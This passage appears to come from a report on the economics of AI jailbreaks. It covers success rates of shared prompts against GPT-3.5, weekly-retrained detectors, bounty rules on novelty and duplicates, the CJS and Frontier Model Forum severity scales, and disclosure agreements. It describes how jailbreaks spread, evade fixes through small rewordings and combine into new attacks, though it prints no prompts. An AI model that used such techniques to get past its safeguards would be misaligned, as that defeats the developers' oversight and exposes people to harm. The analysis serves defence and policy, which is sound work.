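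A jailbreak's popularity was a poor guide to how well it worked. The researchers tested 129 prompts from the less popular groups on GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. These prompts succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 69% for prompts from the 11 larger groups. About one in eight of the less popular prompts worked more than 95% of the time. Many effective jailbreaks were freely available but little used, presumably because people couldn't tell them apart from the rest. JailbreakChat, a website that operated from early 2023, addressed this by letting users vote on which prompts worked. The votes were also a public good, and each took only seconds to cast.

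Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached websites an average of 23 days later. A developer that monitored Reddit and Discord would have had about three weeks to act before a typical jailbreak reached the websites. OpenAI seems to have taken much longer. Prompts from the larger groups succeeded 69% of the time against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and 67% against the June version. Their success rate didn't fall to 10% until the November version. By then, one of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days.

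The November version apparently recognised the prompts themselves. It refused even simple arithmetic questions when they came with a blocked prompt. This would explain why small changes in wording could make a blocked prompt work again. The less popular prompts still succeeded 16% of the time, and three of them more than 80% of the time. This is consistent with OpenAI having concentrated on the prompts it saw most often, but it didn't disclose its method, and the difference between 10% and 16% is small.

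Developers can now respond much faster, because they can update a separate detector every week, whereas retraining a large model takes months. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on one month of data from early 2023 and tested it on jailbreaks from the following nine months. The share it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over that period, because people had moved on to prompts it didn't recognise. The researchers then retrained the detector each week, using its own outputs instead of human labels. With 0.1% of harmless requests wrongly flagged, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%.

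A detector can learn from its own judgements only if new jailbreaks resemble old ones. Its success suggests that people who shared universal jailbreaks in 2023 mostly made gradual changes to existing ones. The method fails against a completely new kind of attack, which the detector would label as harmless and then learn to ignore. The researchers also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector. They studied only handwritten jailbreaks that worked in a single message, so the results are weak evidence about the long, partly automated attacks that testers now use against the best-defended models.

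*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a developer can learn from a single example of a jailbreak. The team, which included Anthropic researchers, started with one successful example of each of six known techniques. They had a language model write up to 1,000 imitations of each example, then used these to train a classifier that checked users' requests. The classifier cut the success rate of attacks using the same techniques by a factor of more than 240. For modified versions it had not seen, it cut the rate by a factor of more than 15. Wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

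The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% when the classifier trained on the original examples alone and about 1.3% when it had all the imitations. A jailbreaker who posts one working prompt may therefore give the developer enough to block many related ones.

These results came from 2024 models, including two small open ones, and from modifications that the researchers chose, whereas determined attackers would keep trying until something worked. Anthropic's response to Amazon's report on Fable 5 shows that the general approach can work on a current product, but the response took about two weeks. Peng and colleagues add that quick blocking is not enough if a single answer can do serious damage. Quick blocking works better when an attacker needs many exchanges with the model, or tries the jailbreak on minor requests first,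 because the developer has time to notice.

How long a jailbreak works also affects how willing people are to contribute. Suppose that a working jailbreak is worth $10 a day to each user and still costs $100 to find and post. If it lasts 240 days, it is worth $2,400 to each user, and the chance that nobody in a large group contributes is about 4%. If the developer blocks it after two weeks, it is worth $140, and the chance rises to 71%. If the block comes within nine days, the jailbreak is worth less than it costs, and nobody contributes in order to use it.

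Fast blocking discourages people who want attention much less than people who want to use the jailbreak, because most of the attention comes in the first day or two. A quick fix may even help attention seekers by confirming that the jailbreak was real. As developers respond faster, people who mainly want to use a jailbreak have more reason to keep it private, so a larger share of published jailbreaks should come from people seeking recognition. Privacy doesn't protect users of a jailbreak completely, because a developer that monitors usage can find unpublished jailbreaks.

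### When one find leads to the next

People can use a published jailbreak until it stops working. Others can also learn from it and build on it, and what they learn may stay useful after the prompt itself fails. Innovation researchers have studied this effect for decades, starting from a puzzle much like the one in jailbreaking.

People who improve the products they use often tell everyone how they did it. Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel (2003), in *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers*, point out that competitors can then copy the improvement, and manufacturers can refine it and sell it to all users. Using a game-theoretic model, they found that giving the idea away can still benefit the inventor under realistic conditions. For example, the inventor may get back a better product than they could have made alone. Von Hippel (2011), writing with Georg von Krogh, explains such behaviour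 with a "private-collective" model, in which people use their own resources to create a public good because the work brings them private benefits that free riders miss. In the volunteer's dilemma, those benefits are part of r.

Jailbreaks differ from the inventions von Hippel studied in how the manufacturer responds. A sports equipment maker who sees a user's improvement may build it into next year's product, but an AI developer who sees a jailbreak tries to remove it. Publishing a jailbreak therefore leaves someone who wanted access with a worse product, while someone who wanted a safer model gets a better one and has as much reason to share as von Hippel's inventors. A popular jailbreak can occasionally benefit both, if the developer learns that many people use it for harmless requests the model shouldn't have refused.

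The best experimental evidence on how sharing affects later work comes from computational biology. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, recruited 733 members of TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, and randomly divided them into three groups of similar skill. During the two-week contest, all three groups worked on the same task, which was to write a fast and accurate program for analysing genetic sequences.

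In one group, everyone could see all submitted programs immediately. In another, nobody could see anyone else's program until the end, although the scores were public. The third group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group had $1,000 in prize money a week. When sharing was in force, half of that money went to the people whose earlier programs the winners said they had used.

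| Result | Immediate sharing | Secret, then shared | Secret until the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 33 | 43 | 46 |
| Programs submitted | 99 | 236 | 319 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| Best score (out of 100) | 100 | 83 | 71 |

Immediate sharing reduced participation, and those who took part reported working 10 hours on average, compared with 14 in the secret group. But they used their time more productively. Of the 33 people who submitted something, 30 had looked at other people's programs, examining 34 on average. They converged on the approaches that were already doing well and improved them step by step. People in the secret group tried more approaches, many of which turned out badly.

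Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that sharing always produces better results. They ran each arrangement only once, and the task suited gradual improvement because an automatic test gave every program a precise score. The wider search under secrecy could be more valuable when nobody yet knows which approach will work. Part of the drop in effort may also be due to the prize rules, which split the money and so halved the prizes for the best final programs.

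If jailbreakers respond in the same way, publication should lead to fewer independent searches and more variations on known techniques. A contest sponsor that wants many different ideas therefore benefits from a secrecy rule like Gray Swan's. But convergence would make a developer's work easier, because a classifier trained to block one technique also blocks many similar ones. In the experiment, by contrast, nobody disabled the best programs as they appeared, so anything participants learned from one another stayed useful until the end.

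### When publication encourages or discourages searching

A simple condition brings the opposing effects together. Let d be the share of a new jailbreak's value that a published one already provides, and let s be the share of the search cost that people save by learning from it. A person who isn't relying on anyone else to do the work will look for a new jailbreak if:

b × (1 − d) + r > c × (1 − s)

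Suppose a working jailbreak is worth $500 to someone. Finding one alone would take $600 worth of their time, while adapting a published technique would take $200 worth. This person has no interest in recognition, so r is zero.

| Situation | Value of a new jailbreak | Cost of finding one | Worth searching? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has published one | $500 | $600 | No |
| A published one still works | $0 | $200 | No |
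| The developer has blocked only that prompt | $500 | $200 | Yes |
| The developer has blocked the whole family | $500 | $600 | No |

While the published jailbreak works, free riding outweighs learning, because people have no reason to look for another. Even a more skilled person who could find one alone for $300, and would have searched if nobody had published, now stops. After a narrow fix, learning outweighs free riding, because the prompt stops working but people still know how it worked. This can lead to more searching than there would have been without any publication. If the developer instead blocks the whole family of related prompts, that knowledge is no longer much use, and people who can't afford to start from nothing give up.

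Recognition weakens the free-riding effect. Someone who expects a new jailbreak to bring $700 worth of recognition would search in all four situations, even when an existing one works. But the audience may give little credit for a small change to a known prompt. People who want recognition then have a reason to look for something new, while people who want access will settle for the easiest variation that works.

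A technique that one developer has blocked completely may still work on a rival's product, and the published explanation makes it easier for anyone to use there. The last row of the table then applies to one model and the third row to another. Publishing a jailbreak of a well-defended model may therefore endanger the users of weaker models most, since the company that gets the attention will probably fix its own model first.

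### What the evidence from jailbreaking shows

No study appears to measure whether publishing a jailbreak makes people search more or less for the next one. Existing research tracks prompts and conversations over time, which gives some indication of whether people learn from one another but can't separate the effect of publication from other changes.

Published jailbreak prompts became more elaborate in 2023. Shen and colleagues found that they grew longer from month to month and averaged about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts. They were longest in June, September and November, when OpenAI released updates to ChatGPT. The earliest major group of prompts averaged 426 tokens, the word fragments that models process, while a later group that combined several strategies averaged 934. People seem to have built on earlier work and responded to new defences. However, longer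 prompts were not reliably more successful, so people may have copied some of the added text without knowing whether it helped.

Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, which analyzed more than two million conversations with AI models. In a sample of about 104,000, they compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations using 12 measures of complexity, including vocabulary, readability and predictability. The differences were negligible in 33 of 36 comparisons and small in the other three. In the one large collection with dates, users' messages did not become more complex over time. The researchers infer that human jailbreakers have reached a practical limit and are not in an escalating arms race with developers.

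That inference goes beyond the data. The researchers counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's messages and the model's answers as toxic. This measure would count an exchange of insults but might miss a polite request that obtained weapon instructions. Complicated wording is also a poor measure of skill, since a simple prompt may use an idea that took weeks to find.

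Creo and colleagues found that the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and attributed this to updates, but the prompts that Shen's team collected worked almost as well on the June version of GPT-3.5 as on the March one. Both findings can be true if the update improved the model's behaviour in ordinary unpleasant conversations but did little to stop shared jailbreaks. Creo's larger study would then mostly describe casual users, while Shen's would describe the people who copy and improve published techniques.

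Creo and colleagues raise a concern that fits the theory. If ordinary users rarely invent sophisticated attacks, most of the danger comes from techniques that experts develop and others copy. A detailed academic paper could then do more harm than thousands of forum posts, because it would give people an attack they would not have found themselves. The same paper would also help developers build defences, so its net effect depends on whether attackers or developers can use it sooner.

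A contest organiser could measure the effect of publication more directly by repeating the TopCoder experiment with jailbreaks. Some groups would see every successful attack as it came in, and others would see none until the end. To match real conditions, the organiser would also have to block successful techniques during the contest, narrowly for some groups and broadly for others. The number of new techniques each group found after the first block would show whether people had learned something that was still useful after the fix.

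## What a finding is worth once others know it

Bounty programmes mostly pay for being first. When someone posts a jailbreak online, others who have found it usually lose their chance of a reward, even though the jailbreak is now more dangerous because anyone can copy it. The scales that AI companies published in 2026 for rating jailbreaks measure this danger, so payments based on them would work quite differently from today's rewards.

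### What counts as new

Anthropic offers its top reward for each "novel, universal jailbreak", so two people who find different ones can both win it. The condition dates to at least August 2024, when Anthropic offered its first reward for getting past the new safeguards. The company's public rules don't define "novel", which could mean new to the public, to the programme or to Anthropic's own red team. A searcher can check whether a technique is already public, but can't see other participants' reports or the red team's notes.

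Someone might therefore spend 100 hours on a jailbreak and then be told that the developer already knew about it, with no way to check. The developer could settle such disputes by keeping a dated, cryptographically sealed list of known jailbreaks, like the sealed record a sponsor could use to prove it had planted a flaw. If the developer rejected a report as already known, it could open the matching entry for the finder, who would learn nothing dangerous that they didn't already know.

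Paying only the first finder encourages people to report quickly. Suppose someone has a partial jailbreak that would earn $10,000 today, and another week's work would raise that to $25,000. If there is a 20% chance that somebody else will report or post the technique during that week, waiting pays $20,000 on average, before counting the extra work. If the chance is above 60%, reporting at once pays more. A crowded programme should therefore get earlier but less complete reports.

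Companies refuse duplicates because they rarely learn how to fix anything from a second report. But they can learn from it how easy the jailbreak is to find, and the overlap between people's findings can indicate how many remain. Suppose two teams work separately on one model and find 20 and 15 jailbreaks, with five in common. The second team found a quarter of the first team's jailbreaks. If all jailbreaks are equally easy to find, it probably found about a quarter of all the model's jailbreaks, which suggests a total of 60. The true total is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. A developer can't make this estimate if people don't send reports they expect it to reject.

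0DIN pays for some duplicates. It spends 70% more in total when three people report the same low-severity jailbreak than when only one does, which gives friends an incentive to submit the same finding separately. For more serious jailbreaks, early reporters share one reward, so friends gain nothing by colluding.

### One jailbreak before and after someone posts it

Suppose a searcher finds a universal jailbreak on 1 March. A stranger reports the same technique privately on 4 March, and another posts it on X on 8 March. The searcher's reward depends on the programme and on when the searcher reports the jailbreak.

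| Where the searcher reports it | 2 March, nobody else knows | 5 March, a stranger has reported it | 9 March, a stranger has posted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bounty | Full reward | Probably nothing | Probably nothing |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Full reward | Unclear | Unclear |
| 0DIN, serious finding | Full reward | A share, if the stranger also went to 0DIN | Nothing |
| Contest with equal shares per break | One share | One share | One share |

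The entries for Anthropic assume that it treats a reported or published technique as no longer novel, which its rules imply but don't state. OpenAI's latest announcement leaves open whether it would pay a second finder. Contests are the exception because organisers usually credit each entrant regardless of what other entrants have found. They can do this because the total prize money is fixed and their secrecy rules prevent most copying.

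The searcher did the same work in every case. The report was worth less to the developer on 9 March than on 2 March, because by then its staff could read about the technique for free. But the developer also had a greater need to act, and it may not have noticed the post. Anthropic seems to recognise that such reports are still useful, since it wants its programme to collect public jailbreaks too, but it offers no set reward for reporting them and so relies on goodwill.

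### Known jailbreaks that still work

Refusing reports of widely known issues makes sense if the developer has dealt with them, but many developers haven't. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that testers combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques at random 1,000 times and with expert guidance 500 times. About 30% of these attacks were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. FAR.AI noted that other leading developers already defended against the same techniques.

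0DIN retests its catalogue on each new model, but most bounties pay only for discovering a technique, not for checking whether it works on new models. Automated tools now make such checks much cheaper.

FAR.AI's tests also show how hard it is to define novelty. Sixty techniques can form 1,770 pairs and more than 34,000 sets of three. If a developer counted every working combination as novel, it could have to pay a huge amount for ideas that anyone can look up. If it counted none of them, it would refuse to pay for a combination that took skill to find and that its staff had never considered. One compromise would be to pay once for each group of attacks that a single fix can block, but nobody knows how large a group is until the developer has tried a fix.

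If a developer paid for reports of public jailbreaks, someone could post a technique anonymously and then claim the reward for noticing it. A small reward mostly avoids this, because anyone with a new jailbreak would earn far more by reporting it privately. Even $50 might persuade a reader of a jailbreaking forum to spend ten minutes on a report. But it could also bring in thousands of reports of the same few popular prompts, so the developer would have to publish a list of the ones it already knows about.

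### Experiments on paying for novelty

A sponsor can pay more for new ideas instead of refusing old ones. Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tried this in two experiments, described in *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*. They recruited 521 people in April 2025 and 554 in July through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The participants lived in the United States and had said they were willing to see upsetting content, but they needed no red-teaming experience.

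Each person held three chats with a language model and tried to make it produce harassing messages. Software from OpenAI immediately scored every reply for harassment, from 0 to 1. A second program converted each reply into 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, then scored its novelty by measuring its distance from the most similar earlier reply. If the earlier replies were all about politics, one about sport would score as highly novel. Early replies had an advantage because there were fewer others for them to resemble.

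Rehse and colleagues randomly divided the participants into two groups. The control group earned a bonus in proportion to the harassment score alone. The other group saw both scores, and its bonus depended on the harassment score multiplied by the novelty score. In the April experiment the novelty score ranged from 0 to 1, so the other group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply. In July it ranged from 1 to 2, so the other group could never earn less.

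The two scales also differ in how strongly they encourage people to look for something new. Suppose a participant can get either a familiar reply, with a harassment score of 0.8 and a novelty score of 0.2, or an unusual one, with scores of 0.5 and 0.6. If the bonus rate is £1 and the July scale simply adds 1 to the novelty score, the payments are:

| Pay rule | Familiar reply | Unusual reply |
|---|---|---|
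| Harassment only | £0.80 | £0.50 |
| Novelty from 0 to 1 (April) | £0.16 | £0.30 |
| Novelty from 1 to 2 (July) | £0.96 | £0.80 |

The unusual reply pays better only under the April rule. Rehse and colleagues changed the scale so that nobody could attribute poor results to low pay, but this also made the bonus depend less on novelty. The two experiments therefore don't cleanly separate the effect of higher pay from the effect of rewarding novelty. Lower effort doesn't seem to explain the results of either experiment, since the two groups sent similar numbers of messages.

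The main outcome was "novelty-weighted harassment", the product of the two scores. The researchers took each person's best reply from each chat and averaged the results. They had predicted that paying for novelty would raise this average, but it was lower in both experiments, with p-values of 0.025 and 0.037. These come from one-sided tests for a decrease, the opposite of the predicted effect. Two-sided tests, which allow for a difference in either direction, would give roughly 0.05 and 0.07, so the evidence of harm is weaker than the one-sided p-values suggest, though neither experiment showed any sign of the expected benefit.

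People who earned more for novelty were clearly worse at getting harassing replies, and their best replies were only slightly more novel, a difference that could be due to chance. Many participants in both groups struggled to get any harassment. Asking for novelty as well made the task harder, and more replies scored close to zero.

The April rule produced more novelty-weighted harassment per euro of bonus. Part of this is automatic, because that rule pays less for the same reply. The comparison also leaves out the fixed payment everyone received, so the saving would be a smaller share of total cost. In July, with higher bonuses, the novelty group produced less per euro than the control group.

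Results improved when the researchers dropped replies below a minimum harassment score. The novelty group's remaining replies were more novel at every minimum tested, and at some minimums they also had higher novelty-weighted harassment. This suggests that a sponsor should pay extra for novelty only when a finding is harmful enough to matter. But this comparison is less reliable than the main one, because if rewarding novelty made weaker participants miss the minimum more often, the remaining replies would come disproportionately from skilled people, and the group could look better without anyone having improved.

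Paying for novelty changed what people tried. The novelty group's messages were slightly more varied, and on average they covered different topics from the control group's, but the models' replies were no more varied overall. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants had similar ideas about what would be new. If so, the bonus partly shifted participants towards the same new topics instead of spreading them out. Participants could see from the score how unusual each reply was, but not which areas nobody had explored. The researchers propose clearer guidance, such as asking people to look for new topics first and then try for harmful replies.

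The draft is unfinished, with empty sections and missing tables, and in places it gives the number of participants as just over 200. The researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model from 2023 that is far weaker and less well protected than the models for which developers now offer large bounties. Participants recruited through Prolific who struggle to make this model produce harassment may respond to incentives differently from experts who spend weeks on one jailbreak.

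Another difference is that the novelty score compares the model's replies, so someone who used one technique on 20 topics could earn a novelty bonus 20 times. Someone who found a new technique but used it to get a familiar insult would earn almost nothing extra. Developers who offer bounties for universal jailbreaks want new techniques, and already know which harmful questions they care about. Their programmes do resemble the more successful version of the experiment in one way, since a jailbreak has to get detailed answers to set questions before its novelty matters.

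### Anthropic's severity scale

Developers also need to decide how urgently to respond to each jailbreak, whether or not they pay for it. In July 2026, after the US government had restricted Fable 5 over one modest finding, Anthropic proposed a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that companies and governments could discuss the danger in the same terms. Ratings on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

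Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Existing tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target and task it works on | One vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
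| Ease of weaponization | How little effort turns the known technique into an attack | Needs great skill with AI models | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can get the technique | Needs months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain and ease of weaponization refer to different kinds of expertise. One jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but require unusual skill with language models to use. Another might be simple enough for anyone to use but produce only what a beginner could find in a textbook. Reviewers should also lower the score for capability gain when the output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed software flaws and only three are real, an attacker needs expertise to pick them out.

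Reviewers add the four scores to get an initial rating, but stop at CJS-0 if capability gain is zero. They can raise the initial rating but not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: an output that is alarming in itself, such as a critical flaw in widely used software; a weakness that will take a long time to fix; and a jailbreak that becomes more dangerous when combined with others. A narrow or unreliable technique can therefore get a high rating if it produces even one alarming output.

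*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from opposite ends of the CJS scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, while help with a simple database attack found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbreak that finds the flaw today rates CJS-0 because its capability gain is zero, no matter how broad, easy to use or widely known the jailbreak is. The same output would have made it severe in December 2021.

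Rating a jailbreak against what current tools can already do is reasonable, because one that only repeats public information does little harm. But this approach also favors Anthropic in its dispute with the government, because the finding by Amazon's researchers would probably rate low on a scale that subtracts what other models can do. That is a reason to have people outside the company set the baseline, though it doesn't make the scale wrong.

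The choice of baseline is also harder than the Log4Shell example suggests. Anthropic compares a jailbreak with resources such as scanners and public hacking tools, but leaves open whether these include other models that anyone can easily jailbreak. If they do, one developer's weak safeguards lower the ratings of jailbreaks on everyone else's models. A company whose own model has a well-known jailbreak could also rate the next one at zero, arguing that attackers can already get the same help from the first. If jailbroken models don't count, a jailbreak may be rated severe even if attackers could get the same output from a rival's model for $58.

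### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of a similar framework, also for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams have long used to rate software flaws.

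The four qualities closely match those in Anthropic's draft. As Kumari describes them, capability gain is what the jailbreak unlocks, and capability scope is how broad or powerful those capabilities are. Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice, and ease of discovery is how easily others can find and reproduce it. Reviewers score each from 0 to 3. The Forum wants developers to use the results to decide which jailbreaks to fix first.

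The main difference is in how the scores combine. Anthropic's draft treats capability gain specially only when it is zero, whereas the Forum's framework uses it to limit the other three scores at every level, so a jailbreak that is public and easy to use can't get a high rating there if it adds only a little to what attackers already have.

The Forum plans to test version 1.0 on a variety of jailbreaks and is accepting comments until 21 December 2026. Ferreira reports that this version comes with advice not to rely on it yet. A useful test would have several companies rate the same jailbreaks separately. If their ratings differed by two bands, the shared scale would do little to settle disputes.

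### How publication changes a rating

Posting a jailbreak technique makes it easier to discover, so the jailbreak's rating goes up. But publishing what the technique produces, such as the details of a software flaw, can lower the rating, because defenders can add the flaw to their scanners and the capability gain falls, as it did for Log4Shell.

The scores in the following illustration are invented and run from 0 to 3. The plain total adds them, as Anthropic does. The limited total caps every other score at the capability gain score, which is one simple way capability gain could restrict the rest. The Forum's actual method may differ.

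| Stage | Capability gain | Scope | Ease of use | Discoverability | Plain total | Limited total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trusted finder reports it privately | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Someone posts the technique | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Other tools offer much of the same help | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Other tools offer all of it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With plain addition, the public jailbreak still scores 8 when other tools have mostly caught up, more than it scored when it was powerful and secret, and then drops to zero in one step. The limited total falls more gradually and ranks the secret jailbreak above the partly outdated one. Either order could be right for deciding what to fix first, because a secret jailbreak does no harm while it stays secret, but nobody can be sure that only the person who reported it knows about it.

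One weakness in how Anthropic scores discoverability is that a jailbreak can score zero because a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, even if a criminal found the same one last month. If three people who don't know one another report the same technique within a few weeks, it is clearly easier to find than the first report suggested, and the developer should raise the score.

### If rewards followed the ratings

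No developer appears to have said it will use either scale to set jailbreak rewards. Anthropic listed three uses for a shared standard: sorting new findings, launching models more safely, and explaining risks to governments and business partners. Both scales also cover only cyberattacks, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI offer their largest rewards for biology-related jailbreaks.

0DIN comes closest. Hall writes that it rewards people "based on severity and impact", and 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* presents its scoring formula as a way to rank jailbreaks for attention, but 0DIN hasn't said that the score determines the payment. Publication alone doesn't change the score, because the formula has no term for how widely known a technique is, but fixes lower it. The technique that scored 6.95 in the earlier example would fall to 5.2 if it now worked against one of five vendors instead of three,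 and two of ten models instead of seven.

A scale that measures danger would work poorly for setting rewards unless it were changed, because scoring discoverability would penalise the people developers most want to attract. A jailbreak that takes months of specialist work scores lowest on discoverability, and one that anyone could stumble upon scores highest. Posting a technique would also raise its rating. Without a novelty rule, a finder could post a jailbreak anonymously, wait for its rating to rise and then report it for a larger reward. A developer could avoid both problems by using discoverability to decide how fast to respond, but not how much to pay.

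Rewarding jailbreaks more for needing less skill to use would also give people a reason to turn a difficult technique into a simple tool before reporting it. The developer might learn more about the danger, but a leaked tool would be far more harmful than a leaked rough description.

The moving baseline would make long searches riskier. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that another company releases a model that gives the same help freely, which would cut the reward to zero. A jailbreak that takes three months to find has a 73% chance of still earning a reward, and one that takes a year has a 28% chance. Searchers would favour quick projects, although the developer's own staff may be least likely to discover the jailbreaks that take longest to find. Fixing the baseline on the day someone submits a report would protect searchers from slow triage. To protect them during the search, the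 developer would have to fix the baseline at the start of each round, and sometimes pay for findings that no longer mattered much.

Disputes over ratings would also become more expensive. Each band is several times more serious than the last, so rewards would probably rise as steeply. If they started at $500 for CJS-1 and quadrupled at each step, CJS-2 would pay $2,000 and CJS-3 $8,000, so a disagreement between those two bands could cost the finder $6,000. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers already contest severity with FAR.AI, which tests models for many of them before release. An independent hobbyist would have even less influence than FAR.AI. Anthropic's rule against lowering an initial rating offers some protection, but the company would still decide the four scores the rating is based on, including whether capability gain is zero.

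## Confidentiality, coordinated disclosure and legal protection

For any jailbreak, severe or not, someone has to decide who besides the finder and the developer may learn about it. That decision affects how much recognition the finder gets, how quickly the developer acts and whether other companies can protect their own models. Legal risk can keep people from searching for jailbreaks at all.

### Four rules about who may know

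Under permanent secrecy, the finder always needs the developer's consent to describe the jailbreak. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. Immediate publication gives everyone the technique at once. With private sharing, the developer passes the report to other developers but not to the public.

| Rule | Finder | Developer | Rival developers | Public |
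|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent secrecy | May earn a bounty but gains no public record | Fixes the problem at its own pace and avoids embarrassment | Remain exposed if the technique transfers | Faces fewer copycats but can't tell how often safeguards fail |
| Coordinated disclosure with a deadline | May earn a bounty, and gets credit later | Has time to respond, but not unlimited time | Learn from the finder or a coordinator, or on publication | Learns about the risk after a delay |
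| Immediate publication | Gets attention quickly but risks a ban | Has to respond at once | Learn at the same time as attackers | Remains exposed until developers respond |
| Private sharing | Gains nothing extra unless developers pay jointly | Helps its rivals and may get help in return | Can act before attackers learn the technique | Gets safer models but no more information |

These rules can be combined. For example, a developer could share a report with its rivals immediately and let the finder publish an outline three months later.

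### What the agreements forbid

Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak bounty may tell others that the programme exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)", the test questions, details of the safeguards or models, or who else takes part. The published terms give no end date for these duties. Anthropic may share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely, so it could publish research on a jailbreak that the finder isn't allowed to mention.

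OpenAI's July 2026 announcement says only that participants will sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a fuller version of the company's terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." Because the terms cover findings, a participant would apparently break them by announcing that the safeguards had failed, even if they kept the technique secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that neither company's agreement clearly lets a participant warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

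Anthropic treats ordinary security flaws differently. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other companies. But they must wait for written notice from Anthropic before publishing, and the policy sets no limit on the wait. For flaws that Anthropic's own researchers find in other organisations' software, the company's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets a target of sharing details after 30 days if the flaw is critical or high-severity and 45 days otherwise, or after a patch, unless there is a compelling security reason not to.

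Anthropic's unpaid programme for Fable 5 cyber jailbreaks is closer to these rules than to the biology bounty. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic was more open about cyber jailbreaks because the US government was pressuring it, not because those jailbreaks are less dangerous. The difference in subject may also matter. Anthropic argues that publishing software flaws responsibly helps defenders more than attackers because defenders learn what to fix, but nobody can patch the human body against a biological weapon in the same way.

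Katie Moussouris, who created Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell a company about its own problems, especially when they may not get paid. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also quote a commenter on the forum Hacker News who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought the agreement was "a lot to ask". A few comments can't show how many capable people stay away for this reason.

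### When secrecy is justified

A developer that can't fix a jailbreak quickly has a good reason to keep it secret, because publishing it on a fixed date would give attackers a working technique. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that flaws in machine-learning models are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. Even after a fix, a small change to the prompt may make the jailbreak work again, or the original may still work on a rival's model. Anthropic's ban on discussing resolved jailbreaks therefore has some justification.

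A developer with no deadline may take longer than necessary to fix a jailbreak. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of independently discovering the jailbreak each week until it is fixed. A developer that takes 40 weeks runs a 33% risk that an attacker discovers it first. Meeting a 12-week deadline would cut that risk to 11%, but if the developer misses the deadline, the finder publishes and attackers certainly learn the technique.

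| Rule | Share fixed by week 12 | Chance that attackers get a working jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline, fix after 40 weeks | None | 33% |
| Publication after 12 weeks | 90% | 20% |
| Publication after 12 weeks | 70% | 38% |

With these invented figures, the deadline makes people safer only if the developer can fix at least three quarters of jailbreaks in time. A software company may manage that more easily than an AI developer, whose hardest cases may take much longer than 12 weeks to fix.

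Finders can discuss their work publicly without publishing the technique. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep harmful outputs and full prompts secret but let people describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. They would also allow participants to share their findings with governments and other affected developers. This would give the public some information and the finder some credit, with much less risk of helping attackers. An expert may still learn where to look from a general description, so the worst cases could need a longer delay. Somebody other than the developer should set that delay, since the developer benefits from keeping the finding quiet.

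Companies may also have a worse reason for secrecy, which is fear of lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that a written record of a model's dangers could help people sue its developer. A company might therefore prefer not to acknowledge a report. The evidence that this happens is indirect. Barton-Cooper's report to xAI got only an automated reply, for example, but an overworked safety team could also explain that.

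### The Fable 5 suspension

The Fable 5 episode began with a private report. Amazon's researchers found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and the company reportedly told Anthropic first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also reportedly discussed the issue with US officials and raised concerns about advanced models in general.

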